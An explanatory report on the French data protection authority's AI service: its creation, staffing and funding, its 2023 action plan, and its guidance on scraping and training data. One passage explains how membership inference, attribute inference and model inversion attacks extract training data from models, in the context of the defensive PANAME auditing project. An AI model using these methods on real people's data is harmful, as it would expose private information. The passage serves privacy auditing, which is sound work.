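# The Artificial Intelligence Service of France's data protection authority (CNIL)

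## What is the CNIL's AI service, and why was it created in 2023?

The Service de l'intelligence artificielle (SIA, or AI service) is a small department of the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the independent French authority that enforces data protection law. The CNIL (2023) announced it in January 2023 as a team of five, including legal experts and specialised engineers. The English announcement is dated 26 January, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had reported the news on the 25th in *CNIL to add AI division, begin work on machine learning* (2023).

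The AI service supplies the rest of the CNIL with expertise on AI and helps write guidance. It is not a regulator in its own right and cannot fine anyone. From the start, its job was also to prepare the CNIL for the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, which was still a proposal in January 2023. By then the CNIL had been dealing with AI for years, mostly through data protection cases, and that work was much of the reason it created the service.

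### The CNIL, the GDPR and the proposed AI Act

France created the CNIL in 1978 through the data protection law known as Informatique et Libertés. Article 1 requires computing to serve every citizen and forbids it to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. In *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*, Félicien Vallet, the head of the AI service, traces the idea of the CNIL as a regulator of algorithms back to those origins.

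Vallet sorts the CNIL's work into four kinds. The CNIL informs people and protects their rights, for instance by handling their complaints. It advises organisations on how to comply with the law, and the government on draft legislation and decrees (102 opinions in 2023). It anticipates new technology, partly through LINC, the digital innovation laboratory it opened in 2016. Lastly, it inspects and sanctions organisations. In 2023 it carried out 340 inspections, sent 168 formal notices ordering organisations to comply, and imposed 42 sanctions, including 36 fines. According to Vallet, the AI service started from the advisory work.

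Most of the CNIL's present powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It strengthened the authority's powers to inspect and sanction, as the CNIL notes in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), and made organisations more responsible for their own compliance. The workload grew quickly, as organisations reported 1,170 data breaches in 2018 and 4,668 in 2023, according to the answers that the CNIL's chair, Marie-Laure Denis, gave the National Assembly in *Réponses de Marie-Laure Denis au questionnaire*.

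The GDPR covers AI because it covers any processing of personal data, whatever the technique, and the CNIL treats AI as one form of processing. The material developers gather to train a model, often by copying it from public websites, can contain personal data. So can what users enter, such as the minutes of a meeting they ask a chatbot to summarise. A system can also disclose personal data from its training material. Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe, then the CNIL's secretary general, gave Paris councillors an example in September 2024, recorded in the Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024). A system trained on named water records might, when asked about a particular resident, reveal that person's address, water consumption and meter code.

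So the usual GDPR principles apply. The developer needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose, and must collect no more data than that purpose requires, keep it accurate and secure, delete it once it is no longer needed, and let people see, correct or object to the use of their data. These principles are hard to apply to machine learning, partly because training often takes very large volumes of data, while the law requires using as little as possible. It was also unclear what legal status a model has once it has been trained on personal data, or how a person could exercise the right to object in relation to such a model. Vallet lists these among the new questions that AI raised for the CNIL.

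The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a product safety law, with duties that increase with the risk a system poses. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as remote biometric identification in public spaces (with exceptions). It would allow high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or border control, only if they met strict requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Each member state would have to designate a supervisory authority, and fines could reach €30 million or 6% of turnover. Unlike the GDPR, the rules would also apply to systems that use no personal data. The regulation has applied in stages since February 2025.

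### From the 2017 debate to the Conseil d'État's study

The CNIL's first large piece of work on AI was a public debate on algorithms in 2017, which it ran with research institutes, ministries, universities, trade federations and companies, and complemented with a citizen consultation. A report on the ethical questions followed, under the title *How can Humans keep the upper hand?*

The casework was more concrete. Cities and companies wanted "augmented" cameras, which use software to analyse what the people in the picture are doing. As Dutheillet de Lamothe later summarised the CNIL's position in Paris, some of these uses remain prohibited until a law authorises them, while others need at least a formal act of the local council. The government asked for the CNIL's opinion on CFVR, a tax administration project to target audits at likely fraud. Vallet's list of earlier cases also includes the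 automatic scoring of video job interviews, facial recognition in airports, and DataJust, a justice ministry project to build a reference scale for compensating bodily injury. Dutheillet de Lamothe told the councillors that, long before ChatGPT, the CNIL was constantly being asked about cameras that analyse behaviour, software that sorts CVs, and diagnostic tools that use patients' scans.

On 5 April 2022 the CNIL gathered its answers in a new section of its website, where it explained how to deploy AI in line with the GDPR and offered professionals a guide for assessing their systems.

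Outside pressure then came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, which had been studying the use of AI in public services at the Prime Minister's request. It adopted its study on 31 March 2022 and published it on 30 August. The accompanying press release, *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), called for a deep transformation of the CNIL into the national authority for AI systems.

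In its 2022 study, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, the Conseil d'État thought that France could create a new authority for the AI Act but that this was not the best choice. A new body would cost more because it would need its own support staff. A great many AI systems also process personal data, so the organisations behind them would face two regulators who might interpret the law differently and penalise them separately. The Commission's proposal had already combined AI and data protection supervision at EU level by having the European Data Protection Supervisor oversee the EU institutions' own AI. The Conseil d'État therefore wanted the CNIL to do both jobs in France, heading a network of regulators who know their own sectors, such as telecoms, energy and finance, and who might propose sanctions themselves.

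The Conseil d'État attached conditions to this recommendation. It called for an immediate and massive investment in the CNIL, which it said was among the most modest data protection authorities in Europe, even relative to the size of the country, and had received only 25 extra posts in 2022. It also wanted the CNIL to help innovation, and to stop being, or at least stop looking like, only a shield for individuals against a threat. AI specialists and people from the innovation side should join its board, and it should be able to pay for senior recruits. No more than half of any new resources should go to authorisations, inspections and sanctions, because many administrations had asked for early advice and complained that the CNIL's involvement sometimes came too late and was too rigid.

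The CNIL presented this more mildly in its January 2023 announcement. It mentioned the call for more resources and the coordinating role, but wrote in the English text that it would become "one of" the national supervisory authorities for AI. The Conseil d'État had meant it to be *the* national supervisory authority, with the sectoral regulators working under its supervision. The CNIL also left out the new board and the cap on the share of the money that could go to enforcement.

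The CNIL wrote only that the new department "echoes" the Conseil d'État's study, and presented the decision mainly as a way to organise work it was already doing. That seems a fair account of the study's influence. Most of the study's proposals depended on the final EU text, French legislation and the state budget. A department of five was a very small first step by comparison, and the CNIL could create it without waiting for any of these. The CNIL itself described the creation as independent of future changes in the law.

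ChatGPT had been public for about two months by then, and Dutheillet de Lamothe later described its release as a thunderclap. But the release probably explains how quickly the CNIL acted later in 2023 better than it explains why the CNIL created the AI service. The everyday examples in the announcement are voice assistants, job selection and the fight against tax fraud, all familiar from the older casework.

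### The four missions

The CNIL gave the AI service four missions. The service was to improve understanding of AI systems among professionals, the public and the CNIL's own staff, who had to judge a technology that many people regard as a "black box". It was also to strengthen the CNIL's ability to identify and prevent the privacy risks of these systems. Its other two missions were to prepare for the AI Act and to build relations with researchers, start-ups and larger companies.

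The CNIL took a risk by preparing for the AI Act, because in January 2023 the regulation was still under negotiation and the CNIL had not been given a role in it. It still had no role in France twenty months later, when Dutheillet de Lamothe told the Paris councillors that the CNIL had made its case to the government but that the decision was not the CNIL's. Preparing early still made sense because much of the expertise applies to both the AI Act and the GDPR. Examining a CV-sorting tool for bias, transparency and security requires most of the same skills under either law.

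Vallet told the same hearing that meetings with professionals had also provided the material for the CNIL's practical sheets on developing AI. The CNIL began this work with training databases, a subject it took up on the day it announced the service.

### Its place in the CNIL, and who can sanction

The CNIL placed the new service in its technology and innovation directorate, then led by Bertrand Pailhès. He had coordinated France's national AI strategy from July 2018 and joined the CNIL in November 2019, according to the IAPP's *Bertrand Pailhés*. The CNIL appointed Michel Combot to succeed him in October 2024. By June 2026, Rémi Stefanini was the director.

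The directorate added artificial intelligence to its name between December 2024 and June 2025. The CNIL's *Décision du 11 décembre 2024 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2024), which sets out who may sign what, still lists Combot as director of technologies and innovation. The CNIL's *Décision du 2 juin 2025 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2025) lists him as director of technologies, innovation and artificial intelligence.

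Vallet was running the service by September 2023, when he gave an interview as its head (Vallet, 2023, *Is it possible to regulate AI?*), and he still held the post at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He came to the CNIL from the National Audiovisual Institute, where he did research on speech and multimedia. He also writes for LINC.

From the start, the CNIL intended the service to work with all its other departments. Its closest partner is the legal directorate, headed by Thomas Dautieu. Together they draft soft law, meaning guidelines, recommendations and practical sheets that explain how the CNIL interprets the law without creating new binding rules. They also work together on the government's requests for opinions, and the legal directorate can call in the service when a public body or company needs advice on a particularly complex AI system. This relationship has since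 become formal, and a more recent job advertisement, *Ingénieure / ingénieur IA au service de l'intelligence artificielle*, places the service under the joint authority of the technology director and the legal director.

Dutheillet de Lamothe described the CNIL's soft law as a kind of bargain. Organisations that follow its guidance can expect the CNIL to treat them as compliant, and if a court later reads the law differently, the CNIL will tell them and give them time to adapt. He admitted that this depends on good faith, since no law lets the CNIL give binding assurances like those the French tax office can give.

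The service contributes to the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national data protection authorities agree on common positions. It also runs experiments with LINC, which is in the same directorate on the CNIL's organisation chart.

The service assists with enforcement but does not make the decisions. It can help colleagues investigate a complaint about an AI system or work out what the organisation should put right. A separate directorate handles complaints, and another carries out inspections and prepares sanctions. The chair issues formal notices and reminders of legal obligations. The restricted committee (*formation restreinte*) imposes fines. The CNIL's members elect this panel from among themselves, and the chair does not sit on it.

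The CNIL kept this division even after AI was added to the directorate's name. The CNIL's *Décision du 15 juin 2026 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2026) allows the director and deputy director for inspections and sanctions, and their counterparts for complaints, to sign certain corrective measures on the chair's behalf. It allows Stefanini, whose directorate includes the AI service, to sign for the release of administrative documents.

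## What staff and money does the service have?

The AI service began with five people in January 2023. In the CNIL's annual report of May 2026, Marie-Laure Denis, the chair, said the service had six people and would have to grow. The service has no published budget of its own.

### Between five and eight people

Job advertisements give slightly higher numbers. A CNIL advertisement for an AI engineer, online around April 2025, describes a team of seven including its head. Another, from about April 2026, gives eight, only weeks before the annual report gave six. The advertisements may include the vacant post, or temporary staff whom the annual report leaves out, but the CNIL does not explain the difference. Six is the safer figure because it comes from the chair in an official report. The CNIL has not published a figure for the end of 2026.

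| Year | CNIL staff (full-time equivalents) | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 270 | did not yet exist |
| 2023 | 288 | 5 (January) |
| 2024 | 298 | no figure |
| 2025 | 303 | 7 (advertisement, about April) |
| 2026 | no new posts | 8 (advertisement, about April); 6 (annual report, May) |

The middle column counts people by the share of the year they work, so someone who joins in July adds 0.5 to the total. This probably explains why the CNIL received six new posts in 2025 but its total rose by only five.

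The 2025 advertisement offered a permanent contract at €45,000 to €65,000 a year, including bonuses. Candidates needed at least three years' experience and a solid background in market surveillance, auditing or certification. Only French nationals could apply, because the CNIL classes the job as a "sovereignty" post. The recruit would help the CNIL prepare for its duties under the AI Act, which the advertisement still called "potential".

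### What six people cost

The state budget is not detailed enough to show what the service costs. *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, the annex to the 2026 finance bill that covers the CNIL, divides spending into programmes and then into "actions", and the whole CNIL is a single action.

The service's pay costs can still be roughly estimated from the CNIL's average. The CNIL's 2025 budget was €30.2 million, of which about €26 million was for pay. It spent €25.3 million on pay and filled 97% of its 303 full-time equivalents (FTE), or about 294, so the average was about €86,000 per FTE. At that rate, six people would cost about €516,000 a year and eight would cost nearly €700,000.

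This assumes that the average cost per employee is the same in the service as across the CNIL, and it leaves out premises, equipment and computing. The assumption looks reasonable because employers in France pay substantial social contributions on top of salaries like those in the advertisement.

The service's six people make up about 2% of the CNIL's staff and a little under a fifth of its technology directorate, which has 11% of the staff, or about 33 people.

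### AI work in the rest of the CNIL

The AI service's headcount understates how many people at the CNIL work on AI. The organisation chart in the CNIL's English brochure (2026) puts two other units, LINC and the technological expertise department, beside the AI service in the technology directorate. The legal directorate, which helps to write the AI guidance, has nearly 60 people, or 19% of the CNIL's staff. Inspectors and complaints handlers also deal with AI systems when a case involves one.

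Denis told deputies in December 2025 that the CNIL also had a three-person team of economists, which had been studying business models based on personal data since 2023 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025). The team will continue to study the uses of AI, among other subjects, until 2028, according to Mondaq's *The CNIL's Economic Analysis Unit Unveils Its 2026-2028 Work Programme*.

Projects often draw on several of these units. Denis (2024), in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, told the National Assembly that each project selected for the CNIL's sandbox, a programme of tailored advice, gets six months of help from some mix of lawyers, engineers and AI analysts. She presented the AI service, the economists and a stronger LINC together as a "first response" to the CNIL's need for wider expertise.

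The CNIL does not publish how much of these other people's time goes to AI. Most of them have a full load of other work, and it is growing. The CNIL received 16,109 complaints in 2023 and 20,150 in 2025, a rise of 25%, while its staff grew by 5%. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026), Denis told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that complaints in the first three months of that year were 75% higher than a year earlier. She could not say why. The other units can lend the AI service expertise, but they can hardly spare many people.

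### How the CNIL gets new posts

The CNIL cannot enlarge the service at will, because each year's finance act caps the authority's total staff and the government tells it how many net new posts it may create. It also cannot fund extra staff from its operating money, because French budget law does not allow a public body to spend operating credits on pay.

Under this system, the CNIL's staff grew from 198 in 2017 to 288 in 2023, mainly to cope with the GDPR. In January 2024, Denis acknowledged that the authorities had taken the CNIL's needs into account since 2018. The CNIL set up the AI service near the end of this expansion. The CNIL as a whole gained 25 full-time-equivalent posts in 2022 and 18 in 2023, then 10 in 2024 and five in 2025.

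A multi-year budget plan included ten new posts for the CNIL in 2025. The government initially notified it of eight, and it ended up with six. Two went to the complaints directorate, one to inspections and sanctions, one to public information, and two to the general secretariat for an anti-scam filter, digital accessibility and communications. The technology directorate, which includes the AI service, got none. The CNIL received no new posts for 2026.

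The CNIL could still move people between departments or replace those who leave. In 2025 it also left 3% of its staff ceiling unfilled, or about nine FTE, which is more than the whole AI service. The CNIL attributes this to slow recruitment and normal turnover, and says it used the gap to give its operational directorates extra months of temporary contracts. Such gaps open and close during the year, so they are a poor basis for a permanent team.

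The CNIL also has little money to spare outside its pay budget. Of the €4.2 million for running costs and investment, more than 87% goes on unavoidable expenses such as day-to-day operations, training and staff welfare. That leaves about €500,000 for new projects across the whole authority, roughly what the AI service costs in pay alone. The CNIL has obtained outside funding, but can spend it only on specific projects: €348,000 from the state's digital directorate for 2024 to 2026 to make its information systems accessible, and €172,000 from the European Commission for FantomApp, a privacy app for teenagers.

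### The argument in Parliament

Denis has repeatedly raised the shortage with Parliament. In December 2025 she told the National Assembly's law committee that the CNIL's duties had grown more in two years than ever before, while its budget had stayed flat. She said the AI Act was probably the most important addition, and she worried that the CNIL could not fully meet expectations without more resources.

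When the April 2026 inquiry asked her which new legislative tools would help the CNIL, she said that it depended on the CNIL's resources, an answer she admitted was prosaic. She said the CNIL had a quarter to a third as many staff as its British and German counterparts, for roughly the same remit. At least ten parliamentary reports had already backed better funding.

In *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, a review of the 2026 budget written for the Senate's law committee, Masset (2025) made one of the most detailed cases for more staff. He warned that limited resources could hamper AI regulation. The CNIL had told him it needed 15 more full-time equivalent staff for 2026, and he proposed ten, to give it the practical means to apply the AI Act. At the CNIL's average pay cost, ten people would cost about €0.9 million a year. That is far more than the AI service costs, but small compared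 with the €1.06 billion budget heading he was reviewing.

Masset placed France near the bottom of the European table for both staff and money, but some of his supporting figures are weaker than they look. He gave Germany more than 1,000 FTE and about €100 million a year, against just under 300 FTE and €31 million for the CNIL. But Germany also has data protection authorities in its states, which makes it difficult to compare with a single French body. He gave Italy's authority only 150 FTE, about half the CNIL's staff, but a larger budget of €42 million. The comparison with Italy supports the claim that the CNIL has a small budget better than the claim that it is unusually short of staff.

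Masset also called the CNIL profitable for the state, because it had imposed more than €1 billion in fines between 2019 and 2024. By the CNIL's own figures, the total was nearer €640 million at the end of 2024 and passed €1 billion only with the large fines of 2025. The CNIL does not receive the money, so it has no direct financial reason to impose more fines. Denis told the April inquiry that this arrangement was quite normal and that the CNIL's budget plays no part in setting a fine.

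The law committee rejected Masset's amendment on 25 November 2025. It also turned down his requests for extra staff at the media regulator, the Defender of Rights (France's rights ombudsman) and the authority that checks politicians' declarations of interests. Several senators had argued that these bodies needed to work better before they got more money. David Margueritte thought a tighter budget might lead them to rethink how they operate.

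Much of this criticism was about the declarations authority, which had personally annoyed several of the senators. Only Dany Wattebled attacked the CNIL directly, asking where it had been when France agreed to store health data with Microsoft. But according to Denis's evidence in April, the CNIL had always held that a European company should host that database. So the committee's vote is better evidence of its general reluctance to fund independent authorities than of how many people AI regulation needs.

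In the National Assembly, Cathala, Abomangoli and colleagues (2025), deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked in *Amendement N°II-2988* for much more, at least 40 additional FTE for the CNIL in 2026 at a cost of €2 million. Deputies may not increase total spending, so they formally took the money from the Legion of Honour but asked the government to reverse that cut. The €2 million was too little, as it allowed €50,000 per post. At the CNIL's average cost per person, it would pay for about 23 people for a full year.

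They tabled this amendment on 19 November 2025, but the Assembly probably never voted on it. It concerned the spending half of the finance bill, and by 24 November the Assembly was deemed to have rejected the whole bill. The same deputies tried again on 8 January 2026 with Cathala, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), *Amendement N° 760*, which did not bring the CNIL any posts for 2026 either.

### The government's case for restraint

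The government's argument was about public finances as a whole, and it treated the CNIL much like the other authorities in the same budget programme. Szczurek (2025), in *Mission « Direction de l'action du Gouvernement »*, a note for the Senate's finance committee, described 2026 as another year of spending restraint, with exceptions for defence and national security. Under the bill, the independent authorities in the CNIL's programme got no new posts and had to save 2.4% on everyday running costs. The Defender of Rights had asked for 14 posts and got none.

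The secretariat for defence and national security, which oversees cybersecurity, was the exception. It gained 18 posts, while other services of the Prime Minister lost 25. The finance committee wanted to cut another €4 million from the same part of the budget.

The CNIL's funding rose in the 2026 bill from €30.3 million to €31.2 million, or about 3%. Masset attributes the increase across the independent authorities to automatic growth in pay costs. Most or all of the CNIL's extra €0.9 million was probably needed to pay existing staff, though it would otherwise have been enough for ten new people.

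The government's approach has its own drawbacks, because Parliament and the EU have kept giving these authorities new work. The Conseil d'État had called for massive investment, but the CNIL has had to prepare for the AI Act with a total staff that has almost stopped growing.

The outlook for 2027 is no better. In July 2026 the French government's *Plafonds de dépenses en vue de l'examen et du vote du PLF* (2026) reported that the Prime Minister had cut back ministries' requests to keep their spending growth well below inflation. The armed forces were again the main exception, with an extra €6.4 billion. These ceilings leave little room for the larger AI service that Denis called for in May, though they do not determine how many posts the CNIL will get in 2027.

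## What did the 2023 AI action plan promise, and what came of it?

The CNIL published its AI action plan on 16 May 2023, less than four months after it announced the AI service. The English version, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), described the plan as a response to recent news about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound on request. The CNIL planned to continue its earlier work on augmented cameras and also work on generative AI.

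The plan had four strands: understanding AI systems, guiding developers, supporting innovative organisations, and auditing and inspecting AI systems. The CNIL published most of the guidance, though later than planned, and ran the support programmes. The audit strand has produced the fewest visible results.

The CNIL made the first strand a priority for the AI service and LINC. The other three strands depended at least as much on the CNIL's lawyers, inspectors and existing programmes, so most of their results are the work of the CNIL as a whole.

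### Understanding AI systems

The CNIL wanted to study whether AI systems use data fairly and transparently, and how to protect public web pages from scraping, the automated copying of their content. It also wanted to study what happens to the text that users type into a chatbot, which the provider may store and use for further training. Its other questions were about people's rights over their data, bias and discrimination, and new security risks.

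LINC had a dossier on generative AI ready when the plan came out. It explained how chatbots work, covered copyright, data protection, misinformation and malicious uses, and included LINC's own experiments with the tools. In summer 2024 the CNIL began research on methods for explaining a model's outputs, with researchers from Sciences Po and the economics and statistics centre CREST. The more practical results are two tools that deal with personal data a model has memorised.

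A model trained for too long on too few examples can memorize individual records, and someone with access to the model can sometimes extract them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that the GDPR therefore applies to many models trained on personal data. A developer who considers a model anonymous will very often have to show that it resists such attacks. Researchers had published many ways to test this, but companies found them scattered and hard to use.

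In June 2025 the CNIL and three partners launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a common software library for these tests. As the CNIL explained in *PANAME* (2025), it steers the project and handles the legal side. PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital platforms, does most of the programming. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks, and IPoP, a privacy research project, leads the scientific work.

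The CNIL's call for volunteers to test the library, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), describes three main kinds of attack. In one of them, membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker submits the record and looks at the model's confidence, since a medical model that gives a prediction with near certainty may have been trained on that patient's file. To check, the attacker trains several substitute models, some with a given record and some without, then trains another program to distinguish the two groups by their behaviour and applies it to the real model. Revealing membership alone can be damaging if the data come from, say, a register of psychiatric patients.

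Attribute inference fills in a missing detail about a person. An attacker who knows someone's age, sex and postcode can try different incomes and see which one produces the model's most confident output. Attackers use model inversion to try to rebuild the original data. The attacker gives a face recognition model an image of random noise, checks the model's score for how likely the image is to show a certain person, and changes the pixels to raise that score. After many rounds, the noise can turn into a blurred but recognisable face.

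A successful attack proves that a model leaks data. Passing PANAME's tests would support a claim that a model is anonymous but would not settle it, because a failed attack proves only that that method did not work. Unpaid volunteers from companies, laboratories and public bodies were due to start testing in April 2026, and the partners planned to publish the library that autumn.

The second tool, Genmod, is the clearest product of the AI service. In *AI* (2026), the CNIL credits the service with developing it in collaboration with LINC. They released it in November 2025, and a faster version with an English interface followed on 26 August 2026.

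Genmod traces the family tree of open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain on new data, merge with other models and publish again. It builds the tree from public data on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and updates it every week. A user picks a model and sees which models it came from and which ones others have made from it. Searching the whole tree takes about twenty seconds.

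If a model has memorised someone's personal data, Genmod can show which models derived from it may have inherited that data, and so where that person might need to exercise their rights. It cannot test whether a derived model kept the data, which would take an audit of the kind PANAME is meant to make easier. Genmod, which the CNIL still calls a demonstrator, also presumably misses any link between models that developers have not disclosed on Hugging Face.

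### Guidance on training data

The CNIL began work on guidance before the plan, promising in January 2023 to publish material that year on how to build training databases. It left trained models for separate work and excluded the use of finished systems. The May plan added a list of topics to cover from the summer, including how to define the purpose of a general-purpose model, who is responsible for what, how to select data and how long to keep it.

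The CNIL published the first draft sheets in October 2023 and consulted on them until 16 November, according to OpenDataFrance's *La CNIL ouvre une consultation sur la constitution de bases de données*. It adopted the final versions in April 2024 and opened a second consultation that June, on seven more draft sheets and the status of trained models. It published the results in stages, starting on 7 February 2025 with recommendations on informing people and respecting their rights, according to the National Law Review's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDP* (2025). Sheets on legitimate interest and scraping followed in June. In July the CNIL completed the set with sheets on labelling data, security and whether the GDPR applies to a given model (*AI*, 2025).

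The CNIL had also promised a guide on sharing and reusing data. In June 2024, it issued sheets for people who reuse data published online (CNIL, 2024). Organisations that depart from them must be able to justify their choice.

The largest gap concerns what happens after a company releases a model that is not anonymous. In July 2025 the CNIL said it would publish recommendations in the second half of the year on how model designers, reusers and integrators should share responsibility, including for open-source models. AI models were still on its list of planned work for 2026, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. By July 2025 the CNIL had also begun to write for particular sectors. It had published two sets of questions and answers on AI in education and was working on health and the workplace.

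The 2025 recommendations cover the development of AI systems, not their use, so they hardly address the questions raised by AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy instead of only answering requests. In July 2026 the CNIL published a note on agents with the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an advisory council. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) warns that agents weaken users' control over where their data go and make data protection law harder to apply. The note is exploratory, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l'IA et du numérique* points out, and does not have the status of a recommendation.

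### An example: training a model on scraped web pages

The CNIL's summary of its guidance, *AI system development* (2026), sets out most of what a start-up would have to do to train a language model for a commercial chatbot on public blogs, forums and news sites.

The start-up first has to define its purpose. "The development and improvement of an AI system" would be too broad, but the start-up can name the type of system, here a large language model, and what the model will technically be able to do.

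The start-up then needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is impractical, because the start-up has no contact with the people whose posts it copies. It would probably rely on legitimate interest, which allows an organisation to use personal data without consent on three conditions. The interest must be lawful and clearly defined, and a commercial interest can qualify. The personal data must be necessary, so the start-up has to check whether anonymised or synthetic data would do. The effect on people's privacy must not be disproportionate, which depends partly on what they could reasonably expect. A public blogger may be more likely than a member of a small forum to expect strangers to read and even reuse their posts.

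The CNIL is strictest about data selection. Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* lists the measures the CNIL considers mandatory. The start-up must decide in advance what data it needs and filter out the rest, such as bank details or location data. If it cannot filter something out, it must avoid whole types of site, such as those used mainly by minors. It must delete irrelevant data as soon as it finds them. It must also avoid sites whose owners object to scraping through a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not access.

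Some sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, will still get through. The CNIL does not treat this accidental collection as unlawful in itself, a position it bases on an EU Court of Justice ruling about search engines. The start-up must delete the data once it knows about them, unless a GDPR exception allows it to keep them.

Depending on the risks, the start-up may also need to exclude health forums, pornographic sites and genealogical databases by default, collect only pages that anyone can read without an account, and pseudonymise the data straight away. The CNIL only recommends respecting websites' terms of use, unless they bind the developer by contract. But it considers that scraping a site against its terms goes beyond what people reasonably expect. Because this makes it much harder to rely on legitimate interest, a cautious developer would treat the terms as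 binding.

The start-up must also inform people. If contacting each of them would take a disproportionate effort, as it often does with pseudonymised scraped data, it can publish a notice on its website instead. It should generally name every site it scrapes if there are only a few, but it can give categories and the main examples if there are very many. The CNIL recommends informing people some time before training, because they find it harder to exercise their rights once the model exists.

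The GDPR lets people object to the use of their data for reasons relating to their particular situation. As an extra safeguard, the CNIL suggests letting them opt out before collection without giving a reason. If someone successfully objects after training, the start-up must apply the objection to the dataset and, unless the model is anonymous, to the model too. If it still holds the training data, it must by default retrain the model, but it can group requests and take up to three months. If retraining would be disproportionate, it can filter the model's outputs instead. For these filters, the CNIL prefers general rules that detect and hide personal data to a blacklist of people who have objected.

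These rights are limited in practice. The CNIL accepts that current techniques generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person, so someone who asks may learn only that the model could contain their data and that the developer cannot tell whether it does.

### Too lenient or too strict?

The CNIL received 62 responses to its second consultation and published its replies on legitimate interest and scraping in *Synthèse des contributions* (2025). Companies, professional bodies and law or consulting firms sent 43 of the responses, and civil society associations sent only three.

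Several respondents found the guidance too lenient. Civil society groups criticised legitimate interest as the default legal basis and wanted the CNIL to require consent. Some respondents wanted scraping banned in principle. Many argued that people could not have expected this use of their posts, particularly before ChatGPT existed. One association added that developers cannot separate sensitive data from the rest, and so should not be allowed to process personal data from the web on this scale.

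The CNIL replied that the GDPR does not rank legal bases, a view the EDPB shares, and that the legality of scraping depends on the safeguards in each case. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for consent, but it does less to answer the association's practical objection. Excluding health forums removes an obvious source of sensitive data, but people also mention their illnesses and political views on ordinary websites.

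Companies mostly complained about the burden. Criteo (2024), an advertising technology company, argued that relying on legitimate interest should not bring extra constraints, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason. Others thought that this opt-out went beyond the GDPR or was unworkable. The CNIL kept it, but stressed that it was a possible safeguard and not a separate legal duty. For a risky project the difference may be small, because the CNIL also says that whether a developer may rely on legitimate interest at all can depend on offering the opt-out.

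Criteo also objected to treating commercial and public interests differently, arguing that the distinction does not show how risky a project is. The CNIL answered that an interest benefiting only one private company cannot carry the same weight as one that society shares.

The consultation changed the guidance. The CNIL made it mandatory to respect robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs, which the draft had not required. Several respondents who opposed broader restrictions had already accepted that developers could be required to avoid sites with technical barriers to scraping, so the new rule was probably a small burden on the industry. But the CNIL suspended its plan for a voluntary register of organisations that scrape data to train AI, after many of the likely registrants opposed it.

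Together, these two changes did more for website owners than for the people who post on their sites. A forum member cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file, but the register might have helped them find out who had copied their posts. Even website owners get limited protection. In *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), LINC reviewed the technical ways to refuse scraping. It found that opt-out signals had uneven support and offered limited guarantees, and it considered CAPTCHAs far from infallible.

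The CNIL itself thinks that guidance is not enough and has called for specific legislation on scraping, as it recalls in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026). The EDPB is also preparing common European guidance, and its consultation appears to have run until 30 October 2026, according to Dastra, a privacy software company. The CNIL will probably have to revise its own guidance if the EDPB's final text is stricter.

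### Support for companies and public bodies

The third strand relied heavily on the sandbox programme, which was older than both the plan and the AI service. The CNIL had supported 12 health projects in 2021 and 10 education projects in 2022. In the plan it promised a new round on AI in public services, and it later selected four AI projects for it, along with four others that it considered important for data protection. By mid-2025 it had published its advice to the participants, according to its *Artificial intelligence* news page, so that other public bodies with similar projects could use it.

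In 2023 the CNIL also opened an "enhanced support" programme to help innovative companies comply with the GDPR, and the first companies it selected worked on AI. The plan set no targets for how many companies to support or what to achieve, so the programme's success is difficult to judge.

The CNIL's third form of support concerned the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. The law on the Games provided for an experiment with augmented cameras, and the CNIL set up a programme to advise the suppliers. It also made augmented cameras one of its inspection priorities for 2023. The two roles were compatible, since the advice was for an experiment that Parliament had authorised, while the inspectors were to check whether public and private users were following the limits the CNIL had set out in 2022. Still, the suppliers had to take advice from the authority that could later inspect the use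 of their products.

### Audits, inspections and the complaints against OpenAI

In the plan, the CNIL called it essential to develop a tool for auditing AI systems before and after they come into use. PANAME is the nearest result, but it covers much less. It tests whether a model reveals its training data, and does not address bias or whether people receive proper information. It is also mainly for organisations checking their own models, although inspectors could presumably use it.

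Besides cameras, the CNIL's inspection priorities for 2023 were the use of AI against fraud, such as social insurance fraud, and complaints about AI systems. The CNIL said it would check in particular whether organisations had assessed the risks to personal data, informed people and enabled them to exercise their rights. It did not commit to a number of inspections or to publishing the findings, so its work on fraud detection is hard to assess. It has remained strict on cameras, rejecting the use of AI cameras to check customers' ages in tobacco shops, as PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* noted in July 2025.

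The CNIL has also punished companies for scraping. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* describes its decisions against Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the web for facial recognition, and Kaspr, which collected contact details from LinkedIn even when users had restricted who could see them. The Clearview decision dates from 2022, before the plan, and the Kaspr case was about a contact database, not AI training. The decisions show that the CNIL will act against companies that scrape data without a valid legal basis, but they did not test its new guidance on AI training.

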